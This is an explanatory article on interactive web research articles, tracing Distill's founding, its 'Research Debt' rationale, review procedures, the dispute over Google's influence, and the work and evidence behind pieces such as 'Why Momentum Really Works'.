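# Interactive research articles on the web, from Distill to the Transformer Circuits Thread

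## The problem interactive articles were meant to solve

An interactive article is a research article published as a web page with diagrams the reader can operate. When the reader drags a slider or points at part of a figure, the figure recalculates. In machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data, the best-known publisher of such articles was Distill, a journal that volunteers ran from 2016 to 2021. A research team at Anthropic, an AI company, then adopted much of Distill's style for its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Distill's founders started from a complaint about how researchers publish and explain their work, which is hard to understand without knowing how research is usually published.

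### PDF, preprint and conference

Most machine learning papers are PDFs, which fix text and figures as they would look on paper. Authors usually post them on arXiv, a free public server, as preprints, meaning papers shared before peer review or without it. In peer review, other researchers in the field read a paper, write reports on it and advise a journal or conference whether to accept it.

Conferences carry more weight than journals in this field. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025 and accepted 5,290 (24.52%), according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Authors submit a paper by a fixed date, reviewers write reports, the authors respond in a rebuttal, and an area chair (a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers) weighs the result. For 2026, NeurIPS set the full-paper deadline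 at 6 May and promised decisions on 24 September, about twenty weeks later. The schedule leaves little time for extra steps. When some authors in 2025 asked why they could not respond to objections that area chairs had raised on their own, the program chairs replied that doing this fairly would add weeks and derail conference planning. A few journals, including *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, take submissions all year round, as NeurIPS (2026) noted when it announced a track for presenting journal papers.

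Distill's editors argued on the journal's front page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, that researchers who rush to meet conference deadlines often sacrifice readability, which makes their papers harder for every later reader. Also, a researcher who had built a working visualization could seldom get academic credit for it without writing a conventional "proxy paper" around it, which meant doing the work twice. Carter and Olah (2017), in *Distill*, the announcement of the journal, attributed this partly to the focus of existing venues and partly to their medium, since a PDF cannot hold such a visualization.

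### What a web page can do

Distill's first article, *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* (Olah and Carter, 2016), has a good example in its explanation of the neural Turing machine, a neural network with a separate memory made up of many slots. An ordinary computer reads or writes one slot at a time, but the neural Turing machine reads and writes all of them at once, to different extents, so that training can adjust where the network looks by small steps. It gives each slot a weight and reads by adding up the slots' contents in proportion to their weights. To write, it moves each slot from its old value toward the new one by a fraction equal to its weight. For example, a slot that holds 10, with a new value of 20 and a weight of 0.3, ends up at 13.

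A printed paper can show the rule and one or two snapshots of the memory, but on the web page readers can point at the diagram to see which old values go into each new one, at as many positions as they like.

Michael Nielsen, a researcher on the journal's steering committee, hoped for more. In the launch post *Distill* (Nielsen, 2017), he imagined readers changing the models themselves, testing hypotheses and seeing the results immediately. He called this the ideal. At launch, Distill had a handful of unusually good explanations. A later review in the journal, *Communicating with Interactive Articles* (Hohman, Conlen and colleagues, 2020), listed five benefits of the form: connecting people with data, making systems playful, prompting readers to reflect, personalizing what they read, and reducing the mental load of reading. Most of these concern learning. The form's best-known advocate cared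 most about a different use, checking whether an author is right.

### Where the form came from

In *Explorable Explanations*, the interface designer Bret Victor (2011) proposed "reactive documents", in which readers can change an author's assumptions and see how the conclusions change. His example was a California ballot measure that would add $18 to car owners' yearly registration bill to pay for state parks. The reader can raise or lower the $18, or change who gets free admission, and the next paragraph recalculates the parks' budget and the number of visitors. A second example took a textbook description of a digital audio filter and let the reader vary its settings. As the settings change, the marked cutoff frequency moves away from the actual peak, which shows that the textbook's formula for it is only an approximation.

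Victor insisted that the author still had to guide the reader, and he did not consider a widget an explanation if it left people to work things out for themselves. In April 2014 he proposed a workshop for the few people then making explorable explanations. In his email, *thinking about a "Explorable Explanations" workshop/conference/something* (2014), he distinguished the genre from ordinary data visualization by the reader's ability to change the parameters of a simulation as well as the view of it.

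Mike Bostock had created D3.js, a popular programming library for drawing data on web pages, and worked as a graphics editor at *The New York Times*. In June 2014, as Andrew (2014) reported for Harvard's Nieman Journalism Lab, he posted an essay on visualizing algorithms, adapted from a conference talk. In its opening, reproduced in the blog post *Visualizing algorithms*, Bostock pointed out that an algorithm has no dataset to plot, only rules, so the designer has to invent a way of showing its behaviour. The essay covered sampling, shuffling, sorting and maze generation, with several algorithms for each. A reviewer in the American Mathematical Society's *Visualize Your Algorithms* (2014) found that even a brief look gave a sense of how the algorithms differed.

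Within machine learning, the model for interactive articles was the personal blog of Chris Olah, then a researcher at Google, who wrote illustrated explanations of neural networks there. Olah (2017) wrote that by March 2017 people had read them more than two million times, and that most had taken him between 50 and 200 hours. He also wrote that the work had often felt illegitimate to him because it explained other people's discoveries in a field that rewards new ones. The idea of research debt was his answer to that worry, so he had a personal stake in it, though this does not make the idea wrong.

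### The argument of "Research Debt"

In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) compare reaching the front of a research field to climbing a mountain. Newcomers have to climb everything that earlier researchers piled up, and each one who reaches the top adds a little more. Olah and Carter think much of this climb, which people treat as a rite of passage, is unnecessary because someone could have built stairs. They borrow the word "debt" from programmers, who use "technical debt" for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later.

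"Research Debt" bases its argument on interpretive labor, the effort it takes to get an idea from one person to another. The author and the reader share this effort, and the more work the author puts into an explanation, the less the reader has to do. When one person explains something to one other person, the total effort is about the same whoever does the work. But a research paper has many readers, so effort the author makes once can save effort for each of them.

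Suppose that N researchers all want to understand one another's ideas. Each writes one explanation, at a cost *a* that stays the same however large the group is. Each also has to understand the explanations of the other N − 1, at a cost *b* apiece. The cost to each person is therefore

O(a + bN),

where the O indicates that the expression describes how the cost grows and leaves out details such as the difference between N and N − 1. The first term stays put and the second climbs with every new member. For the whole group the reading grows faster still: ten researchers have 90 explanations to read between them, and a hundred have 9,900.

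Olah and Carter use the blog as an example. An average post had over 100,000 readers, and saving 100,000 readers one second each saves 27.8 hours, which the essay rounds to 30.

The same arithmetic shows when a time-consuming explanation is worth the effort. Take the 50 to 200 hours that Olah spent on a typical article, and count all of it as extra effort. With 100,000 readers, the article makes up for that time once it saves each of them between 1.8 and 7.2 seconds. With 50 readers, it has to save each of them between one and four hours. The conclusion depends heavily on the number of readers, and few papers have as many as Olah's blog. Distill's editors later observed, in the notice that announced its closure (Distill, 2021), that most papers have an audience of a handful of researchers, often the same people whom editors ask to review them. The extra effort is therefore easiest to justify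 for ideas that a whole field has to learn.

Olah and Carter also argue that reading time limits the size of a field. As a field grows, its researchers eventually have too much to read, and they cope by specializing. For example, a hypothetical researcher who has 400 hours a year for communication, and spends 20 on writing and 4 on each colleague's work, can keep up with 95 colleagues. If everyone spends 100 hours on writing and this halves the reading time, the number rises to 150. When nobody puts in the extra hours, the field splits into smaller ones whose members no longer follow each other's work.

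Research debt is the explaining that a field has left undone. Olah and Carter attribute it partly to bad prose, but often nobody has digested the idea, or a few people have and the public version does not yet reflect their understanding. Good notation or a good diagram can change how experts think, and an author who cannot explain an idea well may not understand it as well as they could. Their remedy is distillation, which means reworking ideas until others can grasp them. (Engineers also use the word for compressing a large model into a small one, which is unrelated.) In their view, distillation can take as much effort and insight as the original discovery, so a field can neither hand it to non-experts nor wait for one person to write the textbook.

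Few people did this work. Olah and Carter thought bad incentives, such as the wish to make one's work look difficult, were a real but secondary reason. In their experience, good researchers found that explaining their work saved readers effort but left less time for getting results. People who wanted to explain research for a living had no career path and few places to learn, and their colleagues did not count the work as research.

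This diagnosis led to a journal. If the obstacle was recognition, a publication with the usual features of a scholarly journal could provide it. Distill therefore had an ISSN (the serial number of a periodical), registered its articles with CrossRef, the agency that handles permanent identifiers for papers, and expected them to appear in Google Scholar. OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research backed the launch, which included a prize for outstanding explanations. A reader can accept the formula and still doubt that a journal would change anyone's career. By 2021 the editors doubted it too, which was one of their reasons for stopping. The underlying problem remains. In October 2026 NeurIPS (2026) announced that it now asks for a plain-language summary of each accepted paper.

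In a February 2024 postscript to his essay, Victor recommended Distill's articles but complained that almost everything people now called an explorable explanation was meant to teach. He had wanted readers to be able to rebut an argument by editing its models and assumptions. Research debt is a narrower concern than his, because a clear explanation reduces interpretive labor just as well whether the claim it explains is true or false.

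### Neurons, features and circuits

Much of what Distill published, and nearly everything on the Transformer Circuits Thread, is about what happens inside neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. A typical neuron multiplies outputs from the previous layer by numbers called weights and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the neuron passes it on; otherwise it outputs zero. A training process, rather than a programmer, adjusts the weights until the network does its task well.

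*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a car-detecting neuron in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The neuron takes input from earlier neurons that respond to wheels and car windows, and it is excited by wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image and windows at the top. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weight is +2 for a wheel in the lower half or a window in the upper half, and −1 for either in the wrong place. An upright car gives 2 + 2 = 4, and the neuron fires. An upside-down car gives −1 − 1 = −2, and the neuron outputs zero.

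"Wheel", "window" and "car" are features, meaning properties of the input that some part of the network represents. The three features and the weights connecting them form a circuit, a group of parts that carries out a recognisable computation. A feature can be spread over more than one neuron. In the layer after the car neuron, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Another neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call such mixed neurons polysemantic and regard them as a major obstacle. If one neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

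Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a network does by finding such parts and computations inside it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare it to trying to recover human-readable source code from a compiled program. Olah and colleagues argue that claims about circuits can be tested, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. They concede that each claim covers far less than a claim about the behaviour of the whole network.

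Interpretability research suits the interactive form. A claim that a neuron detects cars rests on many images and weights, and a printed page shows only the few that the author picked. Distill published work on interpretability for most of its existence, from "Feature Visualization" to "Activation Atlas" and the series on circuits.

### Timeline

- 8 September 2016: Olah and Carter publish "Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks", which later carries the first of Distill's article identifiers. Three more articles follow that year, as ML Anthology's *Distill 2016* lists them: on checkerboard patterns in generated images, on a network that produces handwriting, and on t-SNE, a method for plotting complex data in two dimensions.
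- 20 March 2017: Distill launches as a journal. "Research Debt" appears two days later.
- 10 March 2020: "Zoom In" opens the Circuits thread, a series of short articles and comments on the inside of a single vision network.
- 2 July 2021: Distill's editors announce a hiatus of one year, which they later describe as indefinite. Two articles on graph neural networks still come out after the notice.
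- 22 December 2021: Anthropic publishes "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", the first paper of the Transformer Circuits Thread, and its authors name the Distill series as the earlier project that had tried the same for vision models.

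## Distill: how the journal edited and reviewed

To win recognition for its articles, Distill's founders gave it editors, outside reviewers and the power to reject submissions, like other journals. But authors submitted a working web page instead of a PDF, reviewers commented on a site for software developers, and anyone could read the comments once an article was published. Distill's guide for authors, which is still online, describes the procedure as it stood when the journal stopped taking submissions.

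### What the journal accepted

Distill accepted four kinds of article. Research articles reported new results. Expositions explained or reviewed existing work, and the editors especially wanted explorable explanations, the genre Victor had named. Commentaries were non-technical essays on subjects such as public policy or the practice of science, with "Research Debt" as the model. Resources and artifacts included datasets, software tools and more unusual work. Anyone planning a commentary or an artifact had to write to the editors first. There was no word limit, but the editors warned against rambling.

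The editors looked for significance, outstanding communication and scientific integrity, and admitted that this meant rejecting good articles that other venues might have taken.

From its launch, Distill also excluded submissions identical or substantially similar to work published elsewhere, according to the rules quoted by HPCwire (2017). The editors explained why in an August 2018 editorial (Distill, 2018). They believed the journal could lend legitimacy to unusual work only if people saw the journal as a primary academic publication, and they did not want an article to look like the "accompanying blog post" for an arXiv paper. So they considered only articles that differed substantially from anything formally published, and they were cautious about work that had appeared informally.

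That caution was unusual in a field where authors routinely post preprints. The *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) also exclude work that reuses an author's published papers, but explicitly allow overlap with arXiv preprints and with workshop papers that do not count as formal publications.

The dual-submission rule also burdened some authors whom Distill hoped to free from writing proxy papers. Authors could skip the proxy paper if their employer accepted a Distill article as a publication in its own right. If their employer counted only conference papers, they still had to write two pieces, and the rule required them to be substantially different.

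### From submission to publication

Authors wrote their articles in HTML, using a template that supplied the styling and standard academic features, and stored them in a repository on GitHub, a site that hosts code and records every change. The repository could stay private as long as Distill's reviewers had access. Authors then emailed the editors to start the process. Distill considered only complete articles and judged them as submitted. Its software turned each draft into a web page at a password-protected address, which authors could share with colleagues for early comments.

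An editor first decided whether the article seemed to fit the journal, which took roughly one to four weeks. If it did, the editor chose outside reviewers with the expertise the article needed. Peer review then took roughly one to three months and happened in GitHub "issues", the discussion threads where programmers normally report bugs. GitHub also stored the article's full history of changes, so readers could later compare an objection with the changes the author made in response.

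By these estimates, an author would wait between five weeks and about four months, somewhat less than the roughly twenty weeks NeurIPS set for 2026. The estimates depended on how quickly authors responded, and the editors admitted in 2018 that the process had been slow and indecisive for some authors.

After accepting an article, the editors made its repository public and moved it to Distill's GitHub account, so readers could see the reviews of every published article. Rejected authors could choose whether to share their reviews. Outsiders could therefore study how an article passed review but had little way to learn what separated accepted articles from rejected ones.

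Review continued after publication. Any reader could open an issue, moderators kept the discussion in order, and the editors could display a serious problem in the article's margin if the author did not address it. In 2018 the editors reported that readers had corrected typos, suggested more thorough edits and started some discussions with authors in the first year. None of these examples is a correction to a scientific result, so they are decent evidence that readers will help edit an open article but much weaker evidence that they will find its mistakes.

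Editorials, commentary and invited pieces could appear without peer review, provided that the editors labelled them clearly.

### The Reviewer Worksheet

In 2018 Distill's editors drafted a Reviewer Worksheet and asked the community to comment on it. They froze it at version 0.3, which has one open question and eleven that reviewers answer with a score from 1 to 5.

| Part of the form | Question for the reviewer | Guidance |
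|---|---|---|
| Advancing the dialogue | What types of contribution does the article make? (no score) | Better explanations, conceptual progress, new tools for thought and social impact count alongside new results |
| | How significant are they? | Allow for length; short articles on a narrow, valuable point are welcome |
| Outstanding communication | Is the structure focused and well organised? | |
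| | Is the writing good, without needless jargon? | |
| | How good is the style of the diagrams and interfaces? | |
| | How much impact do the diagrams, interfaces or tools for thought have? | Includes new abstractions, notation and analogies |
| | How readable is the article, given the difficulty of the topic? | |
| Scientific correctness and integrity | Do the experiments and arguments support the claims? | Consider design and fair interpretation; conjecture is fine if the author labels it |
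| | Does the author critically assess the article's limitations? | Consider how easily a lay person would understand them |
| | How easy would it be to replicate or falsify the results? | Precise explanation, interactive diagrams, notebooks and open code all help |
| | Does the author cite relevant work? | A narrow scope is fine if the author makes it clear |
| | Overall, how strong are the article's intellectual honesty and scientific hygiene? | |

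The worksheet scores communication and correctness separately, with five scores for each. A reviewer could give an article with beautiful diagrams and a badly designed experiment 5 for everything under communication and 2 for the support behind its claims. A single overall score might have hidden the problem. Separate scores matter more for a journal like Distill than for most, because good diagrams can make a weak claim feel convincing. The worksheet has no formula for combining the scores and no pass mark, so the editor had to decide how much a low score should count.

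The question about limitations sets a high standard because a lay person, not only a specialist, must be able to understand them. Specialists can often spot a weakness that careful technical phrasing hides from a general reader. The standard made sense for Distill because its articles attracted many readers from outside their subfields.

The question about replication is more lenient. It covers how easy the work would be to repeat, and reviewers don't have to try repeating it. Interactive diagrams count twice, as communication and as a way to check the results. A diagram lets readers check the results only if it calculates its picture from the model or data under discussion. One that plays back pictures the author prepared may explain the idea just as well, but it gives readers nothing new to test. The worksheet has no question that distinguishes the two kinds of diagram.

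### The changes of August 2018

Distill's editors initially gave authors more help with improving their submissions, because they knew that most researchers lacked the design skills a Distill article needed. When the journal launched, Nielsen presented this commitment to authors as one of its strengths. By August 2018 the editors, all volunteers with research jobs, reported that the help could take 20 to 80 hours per article and that they were badly overstretched.

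Mentoring also conflicted with judging. An editor who had spent weeks redesigning an author's diagrams then had to decide whether the article was good enough to publish. The editor was judging work that was partly their own, and rejecting it meant telling the author that their joint effort had failed. The editors said that this double role could paralyse them. Their new policy removed mentoring from the editor's job, and they planned to focus instead on help that could reach many authors at once. By default, the new rules did not apply to articles already under review.

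The change only partly worked. In 2021 Distill described feedback and mentoring as still its largest function behind the scenes, though editors generally spent fewer hours on them than before. Better rules could not make up for the lack of authors who could both do the research and design the page.

The 2018 policy also covered conflicts of interest. Few people wrote this kind of article, and many of them knew one another. Editors could not help review an article that they had written or could not judge objectively. Instead, the editors would appoint an "acting editor" for that article, someone from the relevant research community who was independent of the authors. The review log would record the acting editor's name, which would become public if the article was published. Editors also had to disclose any earlier relationship with an author.

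Distill had previously found independent editors through its steering committee, with particular help from Ian Goodfellow. Conflicts of interest came up so often that the editors wanted a procedure that did not rely on the committee. The new procedure was quicker, but it let the editors choose who would judge a fellow editor's article. Publishing the acting editor's name partly offset this weakness, because readers could look up that person's connections.

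The editors hoped that a bigger team would reduce such conflicts. They had just recruited Arvind Satyanarayan, who worked on data visualization and human-computer interaction, and they were willing to expand slowly into other disciplines. Each new subject would need two editors, so that neither had to settle difficult cases alone. They also wanted more short articles. They feared that their high standards encouraged authors to hold back early results until they were polished, but they had not yet changed any rules in response.

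### Readers, citations and notebooks

By August 2018 Distill had published 12 papers. Its editors reported more than a million unique readers, over 2.9 million views and an average of 23 citations per paper. They noted that this average would put Distill in the top 2% of journals in Journal Citation Reports, a standard database of citation statistics, but called the comparison somewhat unfair because a journal that publishes very few papers can more easily publish mostly influential ones.

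An average over 12 papers can also depend heavily on one or two of them. An average of 23 citations means 276 in total, so if one article had received 150, the other eleven would have averaged about 11. The editors took their counts from Google Scholar, which covers more kinds of document than Journal Citation Reports, and this probably raised Distill's average too.

Several Distill articles linked to notebooks, which are documents containing code that readers can run in a web browser. To test a paper's result, readers usually have to find the code, install the right software and hope that it works. With a notebook, they can rerun a diagram's calculation at once, and the editors wrote in the same editorial that some new experiments took only minutes. They called this "active reproducibility", meaning that authors should make it convenient, not just possible, to repeat their work.

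Over 6,000 readers had opened the notebooks, around 3% of those who viewed the articles that linked to them, which implies an audience of about 200,000. Opening a notebook falls well short of checking a result, but few machine learning papers have 6,000 readers of any kind, and one capable reader is enough to find a mistake. The editors did not report whether any reader had found one.

### The Distill Prize

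The prize announced at the launch, the Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning, was worth $10,000. Distill could award several a year, depending on how much outstanding work there was. DeepMind, the Open Philanthropy Project (a grantmaking organisation), Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jeff Dean of Google together provided $125,000, enough for twelve prizes. People could nominate others but not themselves, and decisions were due by the end of February each year, starting in 2018.

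The prize was legally separate from the journal and gave no preference to its articles. OpenAI stressed at launch that work from any venue was eligible. Open Philanthropy made a $25,000 grant and also agreed to run the prize, and its *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* gives some of its reasons. The foundation hoped to encourage researchers to understand their systems deeply, and to meet people who could write clearly about those systems and might be open to writing about the risks of advanced AI. It estimated a 60% chance that the prize would run just as well without its support, a 30% chance that it would run less well and a 10% chance that it would not happen.

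Distill's prize received 59 entries, including several lecture series with many hours of material, which the organisers had not expected and had no good way of assessing. In August 2018, about six months after the first decisions were due, the editors wrote that they had not yet awarded the prize. They blamed the delay partly on their own perfectionism and promised a result by Thanksgiving.

The prize page still lists no winners. The notice announcing the journal's closure does not mention the prize, and Distill's front page still advertises it beside the statement that the journal is on indefinite hiatus. The organisers may have paid someone without announcing it, but the prize was meant to give public recognition, and there is no sign that anyone received any.

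### Was it Google's journal?

The sharpest criticism of Distill came in June 2018 from Kent Anderson, who had spent much of his career as an executive at scientific publishers, including the publisher of *Science*. Writing in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing that he had founded, he argued that Distill appeared to be a Google house journal, one run mainly for the company's own researchers, and that it did not disclose this.

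Distill had published ten pieces by 26 authors, and he counted 21 of those authors as Google employees, including 16 from Google Brain, the research group where both founding editors worked. He added that 12 of the 26 had been editors of the journal. Google also owned the web domain, and he could find no record that Distill or its nominal publisher, the "Distill Working Group", existed as a separate legal entity. He emailed the editors and a member of the advisory board, but none of them answered.

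Anderson's figure of 12 is misleading because it counts three people once for each article they co-wrote: Olah six times, Carter five times and Satyanarayan once. Satyanarayan also didn't become an editor until two months after his article appeared. The total of 26 probably includes repeated names too, because otherwise the fraction would mix authors with articles. If so, and if only the editors appeared more than once, there were 17 authors, three of whom had been editors at some point. The same correction lowers the Google figure from 21 out of 26 (81%) to 12 out of 17 (71%), which still leaves Google dominant.

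It also doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Olah co-wrote six of the ten articles, and ML Anthology's *Distill 2017*, a list of that year's articles, includes another by Carter and Nielsen. Founding editors therefore wrote or co-wrote at least seven of the ten, which supports Anderson's worry better than his own figure does.

The prize was open to work from any venue. He also mistakenly thought that it went to authors in the journal, and asked how this could work when nearly half of them were editors. He speculated that Google was silent because being labeled a publisher would expose it to a publisher's legal liabilities.

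Others also saw Distill as Google's. HPCwire had announced its launch as a new Google journal, and a library blog at TU Delft, a Dutch university, repeated Anderson's description. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, disagreed with Anderson on his site, downes.ca. He was not surprised by the verdict from The Scholarly Kitchen, which he called largely an advocacy blog for publishers, and he thought researchers already took Distill seriously without the management layer Anderson recommended. This is a fair answer to the charge that Distill lacked legitimacy, but it has little bearing on who controlled the journal. A commenter on Anderson's post pointed out that IBM and Bell Labs had also published house journals, and Anderson replied that theirs had carried the company's name.

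Carter and Olah had called Distill "an independent organization" at launch, and DeepMind had also described it as independent. It may well have been independent in the sense that Google did not decide what it accepted, and Anderson gave no example of Google interfering. But nobody produced evidence that Distill was a separate legal entity.

The acting-editor rule came two months after Anderson's article. It was not simply a response to him, since the editors had already been using independent editors and had published the draft worksheet before he wrote. The rule addressed the danger that editors would approve their own work, but the published policy did not make clear whether a colleague at the same company, such as Google, counted as being at arm's length.

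Editors continued to write for the journal, though perhaps less often. ML Anthology lists a founding editor as an author on three of the five articles from 2017, and Olah on at least two of the eight from 2019, one of them with Carter. These numbers are too small to show that the rule caused a decline. The editors said in 2021 that they had kept several of their own articles out of Distill to avoid the appearance of corruption, even though they thought readers would have found them valuable.

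## "Why Momentum Really Works": what an interactive article costs

Editors wrote many of Distill's articles, partly because few other people had both the skills and the time. Other authors could write them with a lot of help. The best-documented case is Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017), which Distill's guide later offered to prospective authors as a model. Goh is the only listed author, but he acknowledges many other people who worked on it.

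### What the article explains

Momentum is a change to gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks. Training measures a network's error as a single number, the loss, which depends on the weights, *w*. Gradient descent finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest (the gradient) and takes a small step the opposite way:

*w* ← *w* − α × gradient

Here α is the step size. The method is slow when the loss is steep in one direction and nearly flat in another, like a long, narrow valley. Steps small enough to avoid bouncing between the walls make hardly any progress along the floor.

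Momentum keeps a running total of past gradients, *z*, and moves along that instead:

*z* ← β*z* + gradient
*w* ← *w* − α*z*

If β is 0, momentum reduces to ordinary gradient descent. If β is 0.99, each past gradient keeps 99% of its influence from one step to the next. Goh accepts the usual comparison of momentum to a heavy ball rolling downhill but finds it incomplete, because it does not explain why momentum allows larger steps or why it creates its own oscillations.

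To explain both, he studies a bowl-shaped loss, for which he can calculate every step exactly. He splits the error into independent parts, one for each natural axis of the bowl. Plain gradient descent multiplies each part by 1 − αλ at every step, where λ is the curvature along that axis. The main diagrams show three parts, with curvatures of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and the reader changes the step size with a slider. A later version adds a slider for β. The table gives the factor by which each part eventually shrinks per step, ignoring its sign, so smaller is better.

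| Setting | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, α = 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Gradient descent, best α (1.98) | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Momentum, best α (3.31) and β (0.67) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

With gradient descent, a step size of 1 removes the steep part of the error immediately but leaves the shallow part almost untouched. Larger steps shrink the shallow part faster but the steep part more slowly, and beyond a step size of 2 the steep part grows. Even the best step size leaves 98% of the error along two of the three axes after each step.

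Starting from rest, momentum takes 45 steps to bring all three parts below 1% of their original size, while gradient descent takes 231. In general, if κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, the best convergence factor is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) for gradient descent and (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) for momentum.

Readers can also use the sliders to see a drawback that isn't obvious from the formula. At momentum's "best" settings, the error along the steep axis first grows to almost four times its starting size, and the loss curve rises and ripples before it falls. Goh warns that these settings give the fastest progress only in the long run.

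Distill's editors wrote in 2018 that Goh discovered gaps in his thinking when he turned his mental model into a working diagram, because momentum flattened the spectrum of eigenvalues (the curvatures) in surprising ways. The last row of the table probably shows what they meant. Once β is high enough for a part of the error to oscillate, that part shrinks by a factor of √β per step, whatever its curvature. Axes that behaved very differently under gradient descent therefore converge at the same speed. This is Distill's best example of building a diagram as a form of research, though the account comes from the journal's editors, who were promoting the format.

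Readers can change α and β with the sliders, but not the three curvatures or the assumption that a bowl is a good enough model of a real network's loss. Another diagram traces the first 50 steps of momentum on a chain of 25 variables that all start at zero. Each variable responds only to its neighbours, so a change travels one place along the chain per step, and a triangle of the picture stays at zero wherever the reader puts the sliders. A reader might guess from this that no similar method could do better, but the diagram doesn't prove it. The text proves that, on this problem, no method in a wide class that includes Adam, a popular training algorithm, can beat the rate that momentum reaches.

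### Who did the work

An interactive article needs all the work of an ordinary paper, plus the design and programming of its diagrams. In Goh's case, people shared the work roughly like this:

| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Research | Goh combined existing results on optimisation, from 18 references, into one worked model |
| Writing | Goh wrote the text; Olah commented on everything from its structure to the alignment of equations; Marcos Ginestra advised on the earliest drafts; Nielsen supplied the title |
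| Diagram design | Carter completely redesigned many of Goh's diagrams and gave all the figures a consistent look |
| Front-end code (the code that runs in the reader's browser) | Goh built the original diagrams; Carter made the page run faster; the opening diagram uses a plotting library by Ben Frederickson, Jeff Heer and Bostock |
| Testing | Matt Hoffman and an anonymous reviewer examined the article, and the anonymous reviewer found two non-trivial errors |
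| Maintenance | Readers reported mistakes on GitHub; Osemwaro Pedro found an off-by-one error in an equation, and Dan Schmidt corrected the language throughout |

Pedro's correction is better evidence for review after publication than the typos and editing that Distill's editors mentioned in 2018. Even so, at least one mistake survived in a footnote, which gives the convergence rate for oscillating errors as 2√β, although Goh's own formulas give √β. With β at 0.99, the printed rate would be almost 2, so the error would nearly double at every step.

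An interactive diagram is also harder to test than a printed figure, which has to be right only for the values the author chose. A diagram with two sliders has to work for every combination a reader might try, including those that make the calculation diverge. It has to keep working as browsers change, even after the authors have moved on to other projects.

### The hours

Goh did not publish a record of his hours on the article. Distill's guide for authors estimated that writing and illustrating an outstanding article often took 100 hours or more, which seems to be the total for all the collaborators. In 2018 Distill's editors estimated that they spent another 20 to 80 hours helping with each article. In 2021 they recalled spending more than 50 hours on some early articles, which they compared to the work of writing a short article of their own.

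At 100 hours each, the 12 papers that Distill had published by August 2018 took their authors 1,200 hours. The editors' help adds 240 to 960 hours, for a rough total of 1,440 to 2,160 hours, or 36 to 54 working weeks of 40 hours.

The estimate assumes that every paper took 100 hours, although Distill gave that figure as a common minimum. It also assumes that every paper received between 20 and 80 hours of help, although the editors said only that mentoring could take that long. It leaves out the underlying research, the reviewers' time, maintenance and work on rejected articles, so the real total was probably higher. But editors wrote several of the papers themselves, so the estimate may count some of their hours twice.

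The total comes to between five and eight seconds for each of the million or so readers that Distill had reported by then. By the reasoning of "Research Debt", the work was worthwhile if the articles saved the average reader even ten seconds. But the readers benefited while a small group of authors and volunteers did the work, and several of the volunteers eventually burned out. The editors concluded in 2021 that the main obstacle to more articles like these was the effort and the unusual mix of scientific and design skills they required, rather than the lack of a journal.

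In a blog post, Sam Greydanus described the work behind his Distill article, *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, which explains how a program can learn to predict future rewards. He reread a standard textbook, watched a lecture course and worked through the ideas at a whiteboard. A couple of times he deleted the whole draft and started again. He drew the diagrams in Illustrator and programmed the demonstrations in JavaScript.

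Greydanus advised authors to allow about twice as long as for a conference paper, both to reach a final draft and to get through review, though Distill's own guide suggested a much quicker review. He found the process frustrating but recommended it because he thought it had made him a better researcher. He also found the editors generous with their time, and later helped draft the notice announcing the journal's closure.

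### Whether readers learn more

The case for spending this much time depends on readers understanding more, or sooner, than they would from a static page. People most often cite the review by Hohman, Conlen and colleagues for this. The review is not an experiment, but matches the techniques in more than sixty interactive articles to earlier research on learning. Some of that research is experimental, such as the findings that people remember material better when a quiz makes them recall it and learn more from an animation that comes in segments. Applying these findings to interactive articles is an argument by analogy, since a slider that shows the effect of momentum is neither a quiz nor a segmented animation.

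The review acknowledges that there was little direct evidence that interactive articles work, that large publishers kept their reader data to themselves, and that laboratory results might not apply to ordinary reading. One of the few public figures came from *The New York Times*, which had found that only a fraction of readers touched the interactive parts of its pages. The reviewers also had a stake in the answer, because two of them had founded a magazine of interactive articles. In an interview with Storybench, a site about digital journalism, Hohman claimed only a "moderate boost in information retention".

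Later writers have been less careful. A 2026 paper on generating interactive documents cites the review as showing that interactive documents improve engagement and learning compared with static ones. The evidence for engagement is much stronger than the evidence for learning. Greussing and Boomgaarden (2021), who study how people learn from news graphics, wrote that studies consistently found that interactive visualizations raise interest and enjoyment, but that there was little evidence about how well readers process and remember the content.

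*Capture & Analysis of Active Reading Behaviors for Interactive Articles on the Web* (2019) introduced software that logs readers' behaviour in detail and tested it on three articles. Conlen's doctoral dissertation, *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles* (2021), describes the resulting public dataset of more than 50,000 reading sessions. The logs from a page about tuning a guitar revealed several distinct habits, such as skimming the whole page before reading it properly. Logs like these show whether people use the controls, but finding out whether the controls taught them anything would take a trial that randomly assigns similar readers to an interactive or a static version and then tests them.

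Andy Matuschak, who designs software for learning, raised a more basic problem in his 2019 essay "Why books don't work". He argued that non-fiction books rest on the mistaken assumption that people absorb knowledge by reading sentences, and that readers usually forget most of what they read. He was writing about books and lectures, but his argument also applies to interactive articles, because moving a slider can make an idea clear for a moment without giving the reader practice in recalling it. Matuschak and Nielsen tried to fix this in *Quantum Country*, an online textbook that repeatedly asks readers questions about what they have read. Goh's article asks none, and it is most clearly useful to readers who need the idea while reading or are about to use it in their own work.

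### Cheaper tools

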